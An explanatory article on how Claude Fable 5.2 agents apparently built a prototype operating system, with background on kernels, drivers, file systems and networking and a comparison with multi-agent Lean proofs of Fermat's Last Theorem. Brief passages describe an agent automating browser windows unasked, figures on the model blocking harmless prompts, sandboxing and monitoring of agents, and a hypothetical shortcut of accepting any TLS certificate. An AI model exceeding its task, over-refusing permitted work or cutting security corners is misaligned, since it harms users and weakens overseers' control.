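# The operating system built from scratch by Claude Fable 5.2 agents

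## What did Anthropic announce, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a large language model, and showed a prototype operating system the model had built. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write prose and computer code. An Anthropic engineer had asked for the system and started the model in an empty folder. Fable 5.2 worked continuously for eight days, directing more than 1,000 subagents, each a language model working on one part of the job. The resulting system boots on a laptop.

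Anthropic described the run in a short passage of its launch announcement and in a video, and press coverage repeats that account. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) credits the company for the figures of 1,000 agents and about eight days, and mentions that the system has network access and a sidebar for Claude. The agents built the system "from scratch" in the sense that their folder held no code at the start. But the source code of Linux and several other operating systems has been public for decades, and the model's training text almost certainly included a good deal of it, so starting with an empty folder doesn't rule out a design that closely follows older ones.

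### The model and its price

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Mythos has looser protections, and organisations must apply for it through a verification programme. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older and less capable model often answers instead. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Operating system code deals constantly with privileges and memory protection, which are also computer security topics, so Opus 4.8 might answer some requests from a customer who tried to repeat the project. However, Deutscher reports Anthropic's figure that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than its predecessor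 to block a harmless prompt.

That predecessor, Fable 5.1, was only ten weeks old. The first model of the line, Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 is much better at programming than Fable 5.1. The score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of programming with tools, and from 56.3% to 69.9% on a similar one, FrontierSWE v2. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper general model, is smaller, as Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and 62.3%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and would keep it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. Anthropic gives customers much the same advice, and building an operating system fits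 all three descriptions.

Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (text it writes), a fifth less than Fable 5.1's $10 and $50. It also generates text up to 30% faster. A fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price.

### How an agent works

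A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line and a file editor to pursue a goal. The harness is the ordinary software that runs this loop. It sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the instruction for it. The harness carries out the instruction, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which replies with the next call. The loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool or the harness stops it.

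In June, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a small example of this with Fable 5 (*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, 2026). He had noticed a stray scrollbar in a web application, so he gave the model a screenshot, asked it to look for the cause in the software his application depends on, and left the room. When he came back, browser windows were opening on his machine, though he had never mentioned browser automation. One tool call opened a test page in Safari, waited four seconds, and ran a short Python program that searched the windows on the screen for that page. In a project that lasts for days, such behaviour reduces the need for supervision because the agent finds its own ways to check its work. But the agent also does things nobody asked for, which is one reason developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can reach.

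The loop raises costs because the harness resends the accumulated text at every turn. If an agent has built up 100,000 tokens and makes 100 more calls, the model takes in at least ten million input tokens, which cost $80 at the full rate. Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing text the model has already processed. Fable 5.2 reads cached text at $0.20 per million tokens, so the repeated part of those 100 calls costs about $2. Anthropic had already cut the charge for cached reads by 75% with Fable 5.1, a change that Axios expected to make long-running agents cheaper to operate.

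Price is a smaller problem than the limit of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Work that lasts for days overflows it. A model that wrote without pause at 50 tokens a second would produce about 35 million tokens in eight days, at a cost of just under $1,400. A context window of one million tokens would hold about 3% of those tokens. Real agents write less because they spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, but the output of those programs also takes up room in the window.

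So the harness has to remove older text, either by dropping it or by replacing it with a summary. The agent can also keep notes in files and reread them later. All of these methods lose detail that may matter later. Suppose an agent reserves a range of memory for the core of the system on the second day, but the summary written on the fourth day leaves this out. On the sixth day, the agent writes new code that uses the same range, which looks sensible because the text in its window no longer mentions the reservation.

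A team of agents eases the problem. The lead agent divides the work and starts or directs other agents, called subagents, to do one part each. Each subagent has its own context window. It can read thousands of lines of code and return a paragraph, and only that paragraph takes up space in the lead agent's window. However, the lead agent depends on that paragraph being right.

Mollick (2026), who had early access to the earlier Fable 5, reports in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that it worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. The operating system took eight days, sixteen times as long, although the comparison is loose because it sets a team's project against a single agent's work. Fable 5.2 also led a team of this size when Anthropic used it to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every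 step. That took 30 hours and, by Deutscher's account, 1,000 agents, while an earlier unreleased model had needed 11 days. In one respect the proof suits a large team better than an operating system does, because a subagent can use the checking program to find out at once whether its part is sound, and there is no comparable check for a piece of an operating system.

### What an operating system does, and why it is hard to write

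Programs such as word processors and web browsers use a computer's hardware through the operating system, which is why the same browser can run on laptops with different disks and screens. The core of the operating system, called the kernel, controls memory, the processor and access to devices. It lets many programs share one processor by giving each a few thousandths of a second in turn, and it keeps each program out of the others' memory. The operating system controls each kind of device through code called a driver.

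Saving a document shows how the parts work together. The word processor needs only a line or two of code to send the kernel a request, and the computer's processor then switches to a mode in which the kernel's code has full control of the machine. The kernel checks that the program may write to that file, finds free space on the disk, and passes the data to the disk driver, which turns the request into commands that this type of disk accepts. Disks are slow compared with the processor, so the kernel runs other programs in the meantime. When the disk signals that it has finished, the kernel resumes the word processor.

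The kernel's author has no such help, because there is no system underneath the kernel to catch its errors. If a word processor tries to write to memory that does not belong to it, the processor signals a fault, and the operating system closes the program and can report where the error occurred. If the kernel makes the same mistake, only the kernel itself can handle the fault, and the broken part may be the part that handles faults. On ordinary PC processors, if the code for handling the fault fails and the fallback fails too, the machine restarts without showing an error message. Early in development there may be no way to show one, because the code that puts text on the screen also has to be written. This is a particular problem for an agent, because its next step depends on the result of the last one and a blank screen gives it very little information.

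Devices act at unpredictable times. When data arrives, a network card signals the processor, which interrupts its current work to run the card's driver. Suppose the kernel keeps a count of the packets of data waiting for attention, and the count is 5. Some kernel code removes a packet, reads the count and works out that the new value should be 4. Before it can store the 4, another packet arrives, and the driver reads 5 and stores 6. The first code then resumes and stores 4, although five packets are waiting. Each line of the code looks correct when read alone. Programmers prevent this error by briefly blocking interruptions or by locking the count, but they have to spot every place that needs this protection. Testing is a weak safeguard. If the error happens once in a million removals, a test with 10,000 removals will pass 99 times out of 100.

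Some faults appear in a different part of the system from the one that caused them. In most designs, the parts of a kernel share the same memory. Suppose the network driver sets aside 1,500 bytes for an incoming packet but leaves no room for the 14 bytes of addressing that come with it. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. If that is the list of free space on the disk, nothing goes wrong until the system next saves a file, perhaps minutes later, and writes it over somebody's document. Some kernels contain such errors by running their drivers as separate, isolated programs, though this usually makes the system somewhat slower. These faults are especially troublesome for a team of agents because the work is divided according to the parts of the system. The subagent responsible for files receives the bug report, searches its own code, and finds nothing wrong, because the mistake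 is in the network driver.

Developers make this easier by running and testing the operating system in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, instead of on real hardware. A crash inside the emulator doesn't harm the developer's own machine, and restarting takes seconds. Emulators also suit agents, because the harness can start one like any other program and return its text output to the model. But emulators usually imitate a small set of simple, well-documented devices. A real laptop has its own graphics, wireless and power-management chips, some with quirks their makers never published, so a system that starts in an emulator may fail to start on the laptop.

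## What does the operating system contain?

The finished system has its own kernel, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer and built-in Claude features, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, the fullest of the press accounts. The article also says that Anthropic's video shows the result. The headline of WinFuture's *Fable 5.2 ist da, kann sogar ein vollwertiges Betriebssystem bauen* (2026) calls it a full-fledged operating system, though the engineer had asked only for a prototype.

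An operating system can be very small. *AI enthusiast deletes Linux for a 24KB pure assembly OS* (Tyson, 2026) describes one developer's system that takes up 24 kilobytes, starts in 74 milliseconds and was built to run a small language model. Anthropic's list describes something much broader, a desktop system that a person could use. But each item on the list could be a few hundred lines of code or a few hundred thousand.

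### The kernel and the drivers

A kernel for a desktop system needs start-up code, a way to hand out memory, a scheduler that switches between programs, and a table of the code the processor should run when a device sends a signal. It also needs system calls, which programs use to make requests of the kernel.

The kernel needs more tables to keep programs apart. On a PC, it divides memory into pages of 4,096 bytes and keeps a table for each program that translates the program's addresses into real locations. Two programs can then both store data at address 4,194,304, and the processor will put the data in different places. A small system can work without this separation. *GentleOS, A Simple OS For Your Old PC* (List, 2026) describes a hobby system whose developer compiles the applications into the kernel itself. The system then doesn't have to load programs separately, but a bug in one application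 may damage everything else.

A kernel that boots can be quite small. The kernel written by Fable 5, the earlier model, has about 5,100 lines and boots in an emulator, according to *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*. The sequel, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, reports that the kernel Microsoft ships with Windows has millions of lines. Some of the extra code lets programs run on several processor cores at once, puts a laptop to sleep and wakes it, moves little-used memory to the disk, and keeps decades of older software working.

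The word "own" in Punto Informatico's description indicates that Anthropic's agents wrote a kernel as well as the programs that run on it. Developers often make a new system by putting new programs on top of the Linux kernel. Carney (2026) did this on the smallest possible scale in *Creating a Useless Linux Userland*, using the kernel from a laptop that already ran Linux and writing the first program for it to start. Carney explains that a kernel needs other programs, collectively called the userland, to tell it what to do. The coverage leaves open whether the agents' kernel isolates programs from one another or uses more than one processor core.

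The built-in keyboards of many laptops still follow a PC convention from the 1980s, in which each key press and release arrives as a number. A driver that reads these numbers can be a few dozen lines of code. Supporting USB keyboards takes far more code, because the kernel first has to identify the connected device.

A modern laptop disk reads its commands from a queue in main memory. The driver writes a 64-byte command there, such as one to copy 4,096 bytes to a certain position, and then alerts the disk by writing to a special address. A minimal driver waits for each command to finish before it sends the next, which is slow but simple. A mature driver keeps many commands in progress, retries after errors and handles a disk that stops responding.

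Drivers for wired network cards work in much the same way. A Wi-Fi driver is harder to write because it usually has to load the manufacturer's software into the chip, search for networks and set up encryption with the router. Punto Informatico doesn't specify which kind of network driver the agents wrote. Many thin laptops have no socket for a network cable, so it may have been a Wi-Fi driver, but the laptop may also have used a wired adapter, or the network access may have worked only in an emulator.

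The list includes no graphics driver, although the system draws windows. The kernel probably relies on the laptop's firmware, the built-in software that runs before any operating system. PC firmware can set up a framebuffer, an area of memory in which every four bytes set the colour of one pixel, and the kernel can draw by writing to it. The kernel then needs no knowledge of the graphics chip, but it is normally limited to one fixed resolution and has to draw without the chip's help. The list also leaves out the touchpad, sound and battery management, though a news article may have omitted them.

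### Storage, windows, login and installation

A disk stores data in numbered blocks, and the file system is the code that organizes them into named files and folders. A minimal file system needs a record of which blocks are free, an entry for each file with its length and the blocks it occupies, and folders that match names to entries. The word "permanent" in the published list is informative because a simpler system could keep its files in memory and lose them when the power goes off. The coverage doesn't mention recovery from power cuts, detection of damaged data or control over who may read each file, all of which mature file systems provide.

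In a typical window system, each program draws into its own area of memory, and the window system copies the visible parts of those areas to the screen, with the front window last. It also tracks which window should receive the user's typing. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at four bytes each takes about 8.3 million bytes, so redrawing it all 60 times a second means copying roughly 500 million bytes a second. A laptop can do that but it wastes power, so even fairly simple window systems redraw only the areas that have changed. Mature ones use the graphics chip for this work, and also support several screens, screen readers for blind users, and scripts such as Arabic that run from right to left.

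A video can show a login screen but hardly any of the protection behind it. The screen is easy to draw, and a minimal version compares the password with a stored copy and opens the desktop if they match. This protects very little unless the kernel also labels every program with the user who started it and checks that label whenever the program opens a file. A mature system stores the password only in a scrambled form that is impractical to reverse. It can also encrypt the disk so that a thief who removes it can't read it in another computer.

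The installer copies the system onto the laptop's own disk, usually from a USB stick. It divides the disk into partitions, which software treats as separate disks, creates an empty file system, copies the files and puts the start-up program where the firmware will look for it. On most current PCs, the start-up program must be on a partition in FAT, an old Microsoft format, because the firmware cannot read a newly invented file system. The installer therefore has to write FAT, or copy a ready-made FAT partition, even if the system keeps its own files in another format. Mature installers can also add a second system next to an existing one without erasing it, though an error may destroy the owner's files. The agents wrote an installer, which suggests their system can run from the laptop's internal disk, although the only related claim in the coverage is that it boots on a laptop.

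### From a key press to a saved file

All these parts have to work together. For example, suppose a user types "Buy milk" in a text editor, saves it as list.txt and restarts the laptop. Anthropic has not published how its system handles this, so the steps here follow a common PC design.

When a user types a capital B, the keyboard sends four numbers to the computer, 42 when Shift is pressed, 48 when B is pressed, 176 when B is released and 170 when Shift is released. Each number interrupts the processor, which finds the keyboard driver through the kernel's table. The driver must save the contents of the registers, the processor's small storage slots, and restore them afterwards, or the interrupted program will continue with wrong values. It must also notify the interrupt controller, the circuit that passes on the devices' signals, when it has finished. Otherwise, the keyboard stops working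 after the first key.

The driver turns the numbers into characters. To do so, it has to track whether Shift is down and use the right keyboard layout. The number 21 means Y on an English keyboard and Z on a German one, so a driver with the wrong layout turns "Buy milk" into "Buz milk". If the driver misses the 170, everything after the B comes out in capitals.

Next, the window system passes each character to the window in use, and the editor adds the character to its text and draws it. If the user clicks on a different window and the system switches too late, a few characters go to the wrong program, which can expose part of a password. At this point the line exists only as eight bytes in the editor's memory.

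When the user saves a file, the editor makes a system call that gives the kernel the file's name and the text's address and length. The kernel must check that all of the text lies in memory that the editor may read. Without that check, a malicious program could supply an address in the kernel's memory, and the kernel would copy the data there, perhaps another user's password, into the program's file.

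The file system now has to change the disk in four places. Suppose block 5,000 is free. The file system writes the text there, marks the block as used in its record of free space, creates an entry recording that the file is eight bytes long and stored in block 5,000, and adds the name list.txt to the folder. The order of these writes matters because the power can fail between any two of them. If the entry and the name have reached the disk but the record still shows block 5,000 as free, a later file may overwrite the shopping list. If the record instead shows a block as used when no file owns it, the only harm is 4,096 wasted bytes. Many mature file systems first write the planned changes to a journal, a log on the same disk. After a power cut, the kernel completes any set of changes that the journal holds in full and ignores the rest.

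The disk driver converts the block number into a position on the disk. Many disks use 512-byte sectors, eight to a block, so block 5,000 starts 40,000 sectors into the partition. If the partition starts at sector 2,048, which is common, the right position is 42,048. If the driver doesn't add the 2,048, a simple test still passes, because the driver reads from the same wrong position it wrote to and returns the right text. But the first block of the file system has overwritten the table that lists the disk's partitions, and the laptop may not start again.

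Even a correct write can still be lost. Disks often signal that a write is finished when the data has only reached the disk's temporary memory, which loses its contents without power. The kernel has to send a separate flush command to make sure the data is in permanent storage. Many kernels also hold writes in main memory for some seconds to save time, so they have to send all of them to the disk before a restart.

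The restart clears the kernel's working memory. The firmware loads the start-up program, which loads the kernel, and the kernel has to work out what is on the disk by reading the disk alone. It finds the partition, the folder, the name list.txt, the file's entry, block 5,000 and finally the eight bytes. This is the first step that would expose a file system that keeps its folders correctly in memory but never writes them to the disk. Before the restart, the file would open normally despite this fault, so a video of somebody saving a file and opening it again a minute later would not reveal it.

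### What the Claude features imply about the network code

Deutscher mentions a sidebar for Claude, and Punto Informatico refers more loosely to integrated Claude functions. Customers use Claude over the internet, and a model of this kind would almost certainly be too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so the sidebar presumably sends the user's text to Anthropic's servers and displays the reply. Anthropic has not described the network code, so the account of it below is inferred from this.

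The laptop first needs its own address, which it usually gets from the local router through a protocol (an agreed format for messages) called DHCP. It then finds the numerical address of Anthropic's server by sending the server's name to a directory service called DNS. The code for both can be short because each exchange takes only a few small messages.

Reliable delivery takes more work because the internet can lose packets of data, duplicate them or deliver them in the wrong order. Most programs handle this with another protocol, TCP, which numbers the bytes. If the sidebar sends 3,000 bytes in three equal packets and the second goes missing, the server's replies keep listing byte 1,001 as the next one needed until the laptop resends that packet. A minimal version of TCP waits a fixed time before resending. On a good connection, it would be hard to tell from a mature version, which bases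 the wait on how long replies usually take and slows down when the network is congested.

Encryption is the hardest of the three. Web services such as Claude use TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. The laptop and the server agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone on the network can read, and the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. The laptop needs random numbers that nobody can predict, the correct date (because certificates expire), and a list of the organisations it trusts to issue certificates. Agents taking a shortcut could write code that accepts any certificate. The sidebar would look the same in a video, but whoever ran the local Wi-Fi network could pose as Anthropic and read the conversation.

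A working sidebar doesn't prove that the system has its own TLS code, either. Ricapar's *ClawDOS* describes a 176-kilobyte Claude program for the IBM PC XT, a 1980s machine with 640 kilobytes of memory. The program writes the requests and interprets the replies itself, but a second computer handles the encryption, which would have been too much for the old processor. A modern laptop can easily handle TLS, so Anthropic's agents didn't need a second computer, but they could still have used one to save effort, or copied in an existing encryption library.

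### What "from scratch" covers

The headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* includes the words "from scratch", and WinFuture uses the German equivalent. Programmers usually apply the phrase only to the operating system, not to the firmware and tools it depends on. For example, adriantips, in *boltossource*, uses it for a hobby system in C and assembly language that has its own kernel, windows, network code and web browser. That system still starts through the PC's firmware, and its C code needs a compiler, the program that translates it into instructions for the processor.

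Anthropic's version seems to follow the same convention. The firmware that came with the laptop prepared the memory, loaded the first piece of the agents' code, and probably provided the framebuffer. The agents presumably used an existing compiler too, since the coverage doesn't mention a new one and the leading compilers have millions of lines of code. This doesn't make the claim that they built the system from scratch misleading. Linus Torvalds also used an existing compiler when he wrote the first version of Linux in 1991, on a computer running Minix, a small teaching system whose source code he had studied.

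The model's training is a less familiar kind of help. Torvalds had read one small system closely, whereas Fable 5.2 had probably learned from many. Anyone with the source code could look for parts that the model had reproduced from memory. A copied part would still have to work with the parts around it, and somebody would have to notice if, for example, a file system from one project and a disk driver from another counted blocks differently.

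Agents that start with an empty folder can still download existing code, so it matters what they had access to. Anthropic did publish that for another project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) lists what the team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had at the start. Each agent had the Lean proof-checking tools, a large public library of formal mathematics, a command line and a file editor, but no internet access. The team also received 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in them, a one-sentence sketch of the proof route and 47 smaller results that an earlier run had already proved. Martin and colleagues still describe the harness as general-purpose, which is fair, but their list shows readers how much help the agents had.

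The coverage of the operating system doesn't list what the agents were given to work with. If they had internet access, they could have downloaded and adapted an encryption library and a complete network stack, the two hardest parts of the Claude sidebar, instead of writing them. If they worked offline from a one-line request, the result is considerably more impressive. A detailed specification from the engineer would have settled many design questions in advance, including how the parts should fit together.

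### What Anthropic has and has not published

The table sets the details in the launch coverage against those it leaves out.

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The list of parts, and a video of the system | The design of any part |
| Starting point | An engineer's request for a prototype, and an empty folder | The wording of the request, the tools, and whether the agents had internet access |
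| Work | More than 1,000 agents, eight days of continuous work, including testing and review of the code | Tokens, cost, and how often the engineer stepped in |
| Code | None | Source code, programming language, number of lines |
| Hardware | The system boots on a laptop | The laptop's make and model, and whether other laptops work |
| Performance | None | Start-up time, speed, memory use, and how long the system runs without a crash |

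Neither Anthropic nor the engineer appears to have released the code or a technical account of the run in the weeks after the launch, although a post on a personal account would be easy to miss.

A programmer could answer most of the open questions by reading the source code. They could count the lines, look for borrowed libraries, and see whether the sidebar checks certificates and which network chips the driver supports. A line count alone would be less useful, because agents can write long code for simple jobs. In the Fermat project, two teams proved the same theorem, and the second team's proof was one-seventh the length of the first team's.

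## How can one model direct more than a thousand agents for eight days?

Anthropic has published only an outline of how the agents worked together. Fable 5.2 was the lead agent, and its subagents wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The launch coverage leaves open whether the engineer answered questions or redirected the agents during the eight days.

More than 1,000 agents may have worked at the same time, or the lead may have started them a few at a time. As Nouri explains in *The rise and fall of Fable* (2026), a coding agent can have a tool for starting subagents. The agent writes a prompt, and the subagent begins with a nearly empty context window or a copy of the first agent's. If the lead used such a tool to start one subagent every 11 or 12 minutes, it would start about 1,000 in eight days. If each worked for two hours, only about ten would be active at any moment.

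Anthropic says on its product page that Fable 5.2 coordinated "more than a thousand subagents" in tests, which could mean that many at once or in total. The company can run about that many at once, because it did so for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it fixed the size of that team in advance, at one lead and 999 helpers, whereas "more than 1,000" sounds like a count made afterwards. This is weak evidence that the lead started subagents as it needed them. A lead running ten agents at a time could read everything they reported, but running a thousand at once would need much more organisation.

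### Dividing the work and joining it up again

Osmani warns in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that extra agents make a project harder to manage if they have no way to share tasks or track which tasks depend on others. The lead first has to divide the work into parts that different agents can write at the same time. Suppose one subagent writes the disk driver and another writes the scheduler. A program that reads a file has to wait for the disk, so the driver needs one function that pauses the program and another that resumes it. If the lead fixes the names of these functions at the start, both agents can begin at once, but their code may still fail when combined. For example, a fast disk may finish reading before the scheduler has finished pausing the program. The driver then calls the resume function while the program is still running, so the call has no effect, and the program then pauses and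 never resumes. Somebody has to notice this case and decide which part will handle it.

Agents also waste effort if two of them do the same job. A shared task list helps, but two agents may both see that task 212 is free before either claims it, and both may then write their names beside it. A database prevents this with a transaction, a group of steps that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The first agent checks and claims the task in one transaction, so the second finds it taken.

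When the parts are ready, the agents have to combine them. Most programmers do this with Git, a program that records the versions of a set of files. Each agent can work on a branch, its own line of changes to the project, and then ask to merge those changes into the main version. Git automatically combines changes to different parts of a file and reports a conflict if two agents have changed the same line. However, it compares only text. Suppose one agent changes a function for copying memory so that the destination comes first and the source second, and updates all 40 places that use it. Meanwhile, another agent adds a forty-first place with the old order. Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, but the new code now copies in the wrong direction. The compiler may not catch the mistake because both values are memory addresses.

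A team needs a shared record as well as each agent's own notes, because a subagent that starts on the sixth day has seen none of the earlier decisions. A useful record lists each task's state, the agent responsible and the tasks it depends on, and gives the reasons for major decisions. But outdated entries can mislead agents. If a merge breaks the disk driver and the record still lists it as working, agents will look for the resulting faults elsewhere.

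A lead reduces the number of conversations. A team of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), but only 999 links are needed if every agent deals only with the lead. Everything must then pass through one agent. If each helper sent a 200-token report every hour, the lead would receive about 200,000 tokens an hour. A context window of one million tokens, the size Willison gives for the earlier Fable 5, would be full in five hours. If the lead spent a minute on each report, one round would take almost 17 hours.

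One remedy is to add a layer, so that the lead could direct 30 agents, each of which directs about 32 others. Another is to have the helpers write their results in a shared record, where the lead looks up only what it needs. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes two arrangements that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, supports. In the first, subagents report to a single parent and can't talk to each other. In the second, the members of an "agent team" share a list of tasks, message each other and claim new work when they finish. It's unclear from the coverage of the operating system which arrangement its agents used, or whether there were any layers between the lead and the rest.

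### The eleven-day proof

Anthropic has described two other large runs in much more detail. In both, a team of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In outline, it assumes that a solution exists and uses its numbers to define a curve. One group of theorems shows that the curve must correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetrical function. Another theorem narrows down the type of modular form until the only type left is one that doesn't exist, so the assumed solution is impossible.

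The first run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic announced it in September in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). It used dozens of agents and an internal research model that Martin and colleagues rate as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The agents wrote about six billion output tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 6,000 times.

Early attempts failed. Martin and colleagues report that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, and *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. DAPLab members helped build the platform that solved the problem, also called Prove2Me.

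Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Suppose an agent shows that theorem A follows from B and C, and posts both as new tasks. Another agent splits B into D and E. The platform can now list C, D and E as ready to work on, and an agent with no memory of the project can pick one and start. Once D and E are proved, so is B. This works because Lean, the language of both runs, lets an agent use a statement that nobody has proved yet, so work on the last step of an argument can begin before the first is complete.

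The platform stored each statement and its proof in a separate file that Lean could check independently, so many agents could work in parallel without editing the same files. Agents could also search the platform in ordinary English for results to reuse. DAPLab describes this feature as a way to avoid proving the same thing twice.

According to a timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents proved about 2,100 theorems on the second day and had passed 10,000 by the sixth. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, plus about 533,000 smaller results inside individual files.

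If B is false, an agent may spend days trying to prove it, and deriving A from B and C does not prove A. Before an agent began work on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. Agents also checked each other's claims during the proofs. On the third day, an agent was relying on a claim about the denominators in certain series when another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong. The first agent worked through the objection, agreed, and gave up its planned approach.

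The agents were less good at estimating how long a task would take. On the fourth day, one agent had labelled a result as a few days' work, but a second saw that the proof would need Ribet's theorem, one of the deepest parts of the argument, which the project had estimated would take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, another major part. By mid-afternoon the estimate was between a few days and about a week, and the agents finished that evening. A lead that assigns helpers based on such estimates will sometimes send many of them to the wrong place, so it has to keep revising the plan.

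A shared record can spread news without any agent having to remember who is waiting for it. That same evening, Prove2Me marked a central part of Mazur's theorem as proved, and within a few minutes three agents had each read the new status on the platform.

### A thousand agents and a database

Martin and colleagues then tested whether agents could produce the proof with general-purpose tools, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. The 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, ran on an early version of Fable 5.2. Their list of 60 statements consisted of the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. The researchers prompted the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them. They prompted the helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. They gave the team no other structure.

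Anthropic first ran all of a team's agents on one shared machine, which reached its limit at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor time. For the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own share of the hardware. The virtual machines also served as sandboxes, and Anthropic automatically monitored the agents before and after they acted.

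The agents ran on separate machines and couldn't see one another's files, so they shared their work through a Git repository and a Postgres database. The repository held the Lean files and the plans, and the database held the instructions, tasks and notes. Postgres is a widely used database program that can handle changes from many users at once. Anthropic chose this kind of database partly because Claude already knew its query language, SQL.

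A helper could claim a task in the database and read the notes other agents had left there. It then wrote a proof on its own Git branch and checked it with Lean on its own machine. If the check succeeded, the helper asked to merge the proof into the main branch, where a grading program checked the submissions for the 60 statements. It then logged the finished task in the database, so the lead could follow the project by querying a table instead of reading 999 reports.

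The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. These were probably meant to keep the lead from stopping early, since the agent loop can end when the model replies without calling a tool. If the lead stopped to report good progress, hundreds of helpers might be left without new work.

The team finished in 28.7 hours and used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the August team. That averages two million per agent, twice what a context window of one million tokens can hold, even before counting the files and error messages the agents read. The work must have relied heavily on text stored outside the context windows.

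The new run was about nine times as fast as the old one, but Anthropic had changed the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the database or the larger team. DAPLab had taken the August result as evidence that agents' working environment matters as much as the model. The later run weakens the case for a specialised platform, since an ordinary database was enough. But the database still gave the agents a shared record, which the failed early attempts had lacked.

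### What people contributed

The table compares the two proofs with the operating system.

| | August proof | 1,000-agent proof | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal research model | Early version of Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers at once | More than 1,000, perhaps not at once |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | About 8 days |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | Postgres database and Git | Not published |
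| Starting material | One-line statement of the theorem and existing public Lean projects | 60 statements, definitions, a one-sentence route, 47 proved results and a public library | A request and an empty folder; tools and reference material not published |
| People during the run | Comments on priorities, encouragement | No steering | Not published |

In August, the only mathematics or Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic's timeline makes this sound minor, while Martin and colleagues, who had reason to stress the contrast with their own run, write of "direction from a researcher". Even one sentence from an expert may save days if dozens of agents are working on a part that the proof doesn't need.

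The agents also drew heavily on earlier human work. They adapted 106 files from existing projects, including one started by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London. In *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, Buzzard says they followed the route in a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The agents had to fill in an enormous number of details, but specialists had already worked out the overall plan and explained it in print.

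*1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes the later team as one manager and 999 assistants with no human to direct them. That is accurate for the 28.7-hour run, but people had already chosen the hierarchy and supplied 59 milestones, which divided the problem into pieces. The lead still had to divide the work much further, since there were about 17 agents for each milestone. The 47 results from the August proof are a tiny fraction of its 29,511 theorems, but they may have saved a disproportionate amount of effort if they included difficult ones.

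An operating system comes with a similar ready-made plan. Textbooks on the subject divide a system into memory management, scheduling, drivers and file storage, and the model had almost certainly learned this in training. The lead could start from that division without help from the engineer. It would still have to decide how the parts fit together in this system, and a few comments from an experienced programmer would help most with that. Anthropic called the August run largely autonomous although people commented during it, so people may also have commented during the operating system run, which Anthropic described as continuous work.

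### What carries over to an operating system

Anthropic hasn't described how the operating system agents organised their work, so any lesson from the Fermat runs is an inference. General tools like a task database, Git branches and a written plan should carry over easily from proofs to kernel code. The main difference is that no program like Lean can check each part as soon as an agent finishes it.

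Many parts of an operating system can't run in place until the kernel boots. The window system needs memory from the kernel, the file system needs the disk driver, and the disk driver may need working interrupts. If the lead started 1,000 agents in the first hour, most would have no system to test their code on.

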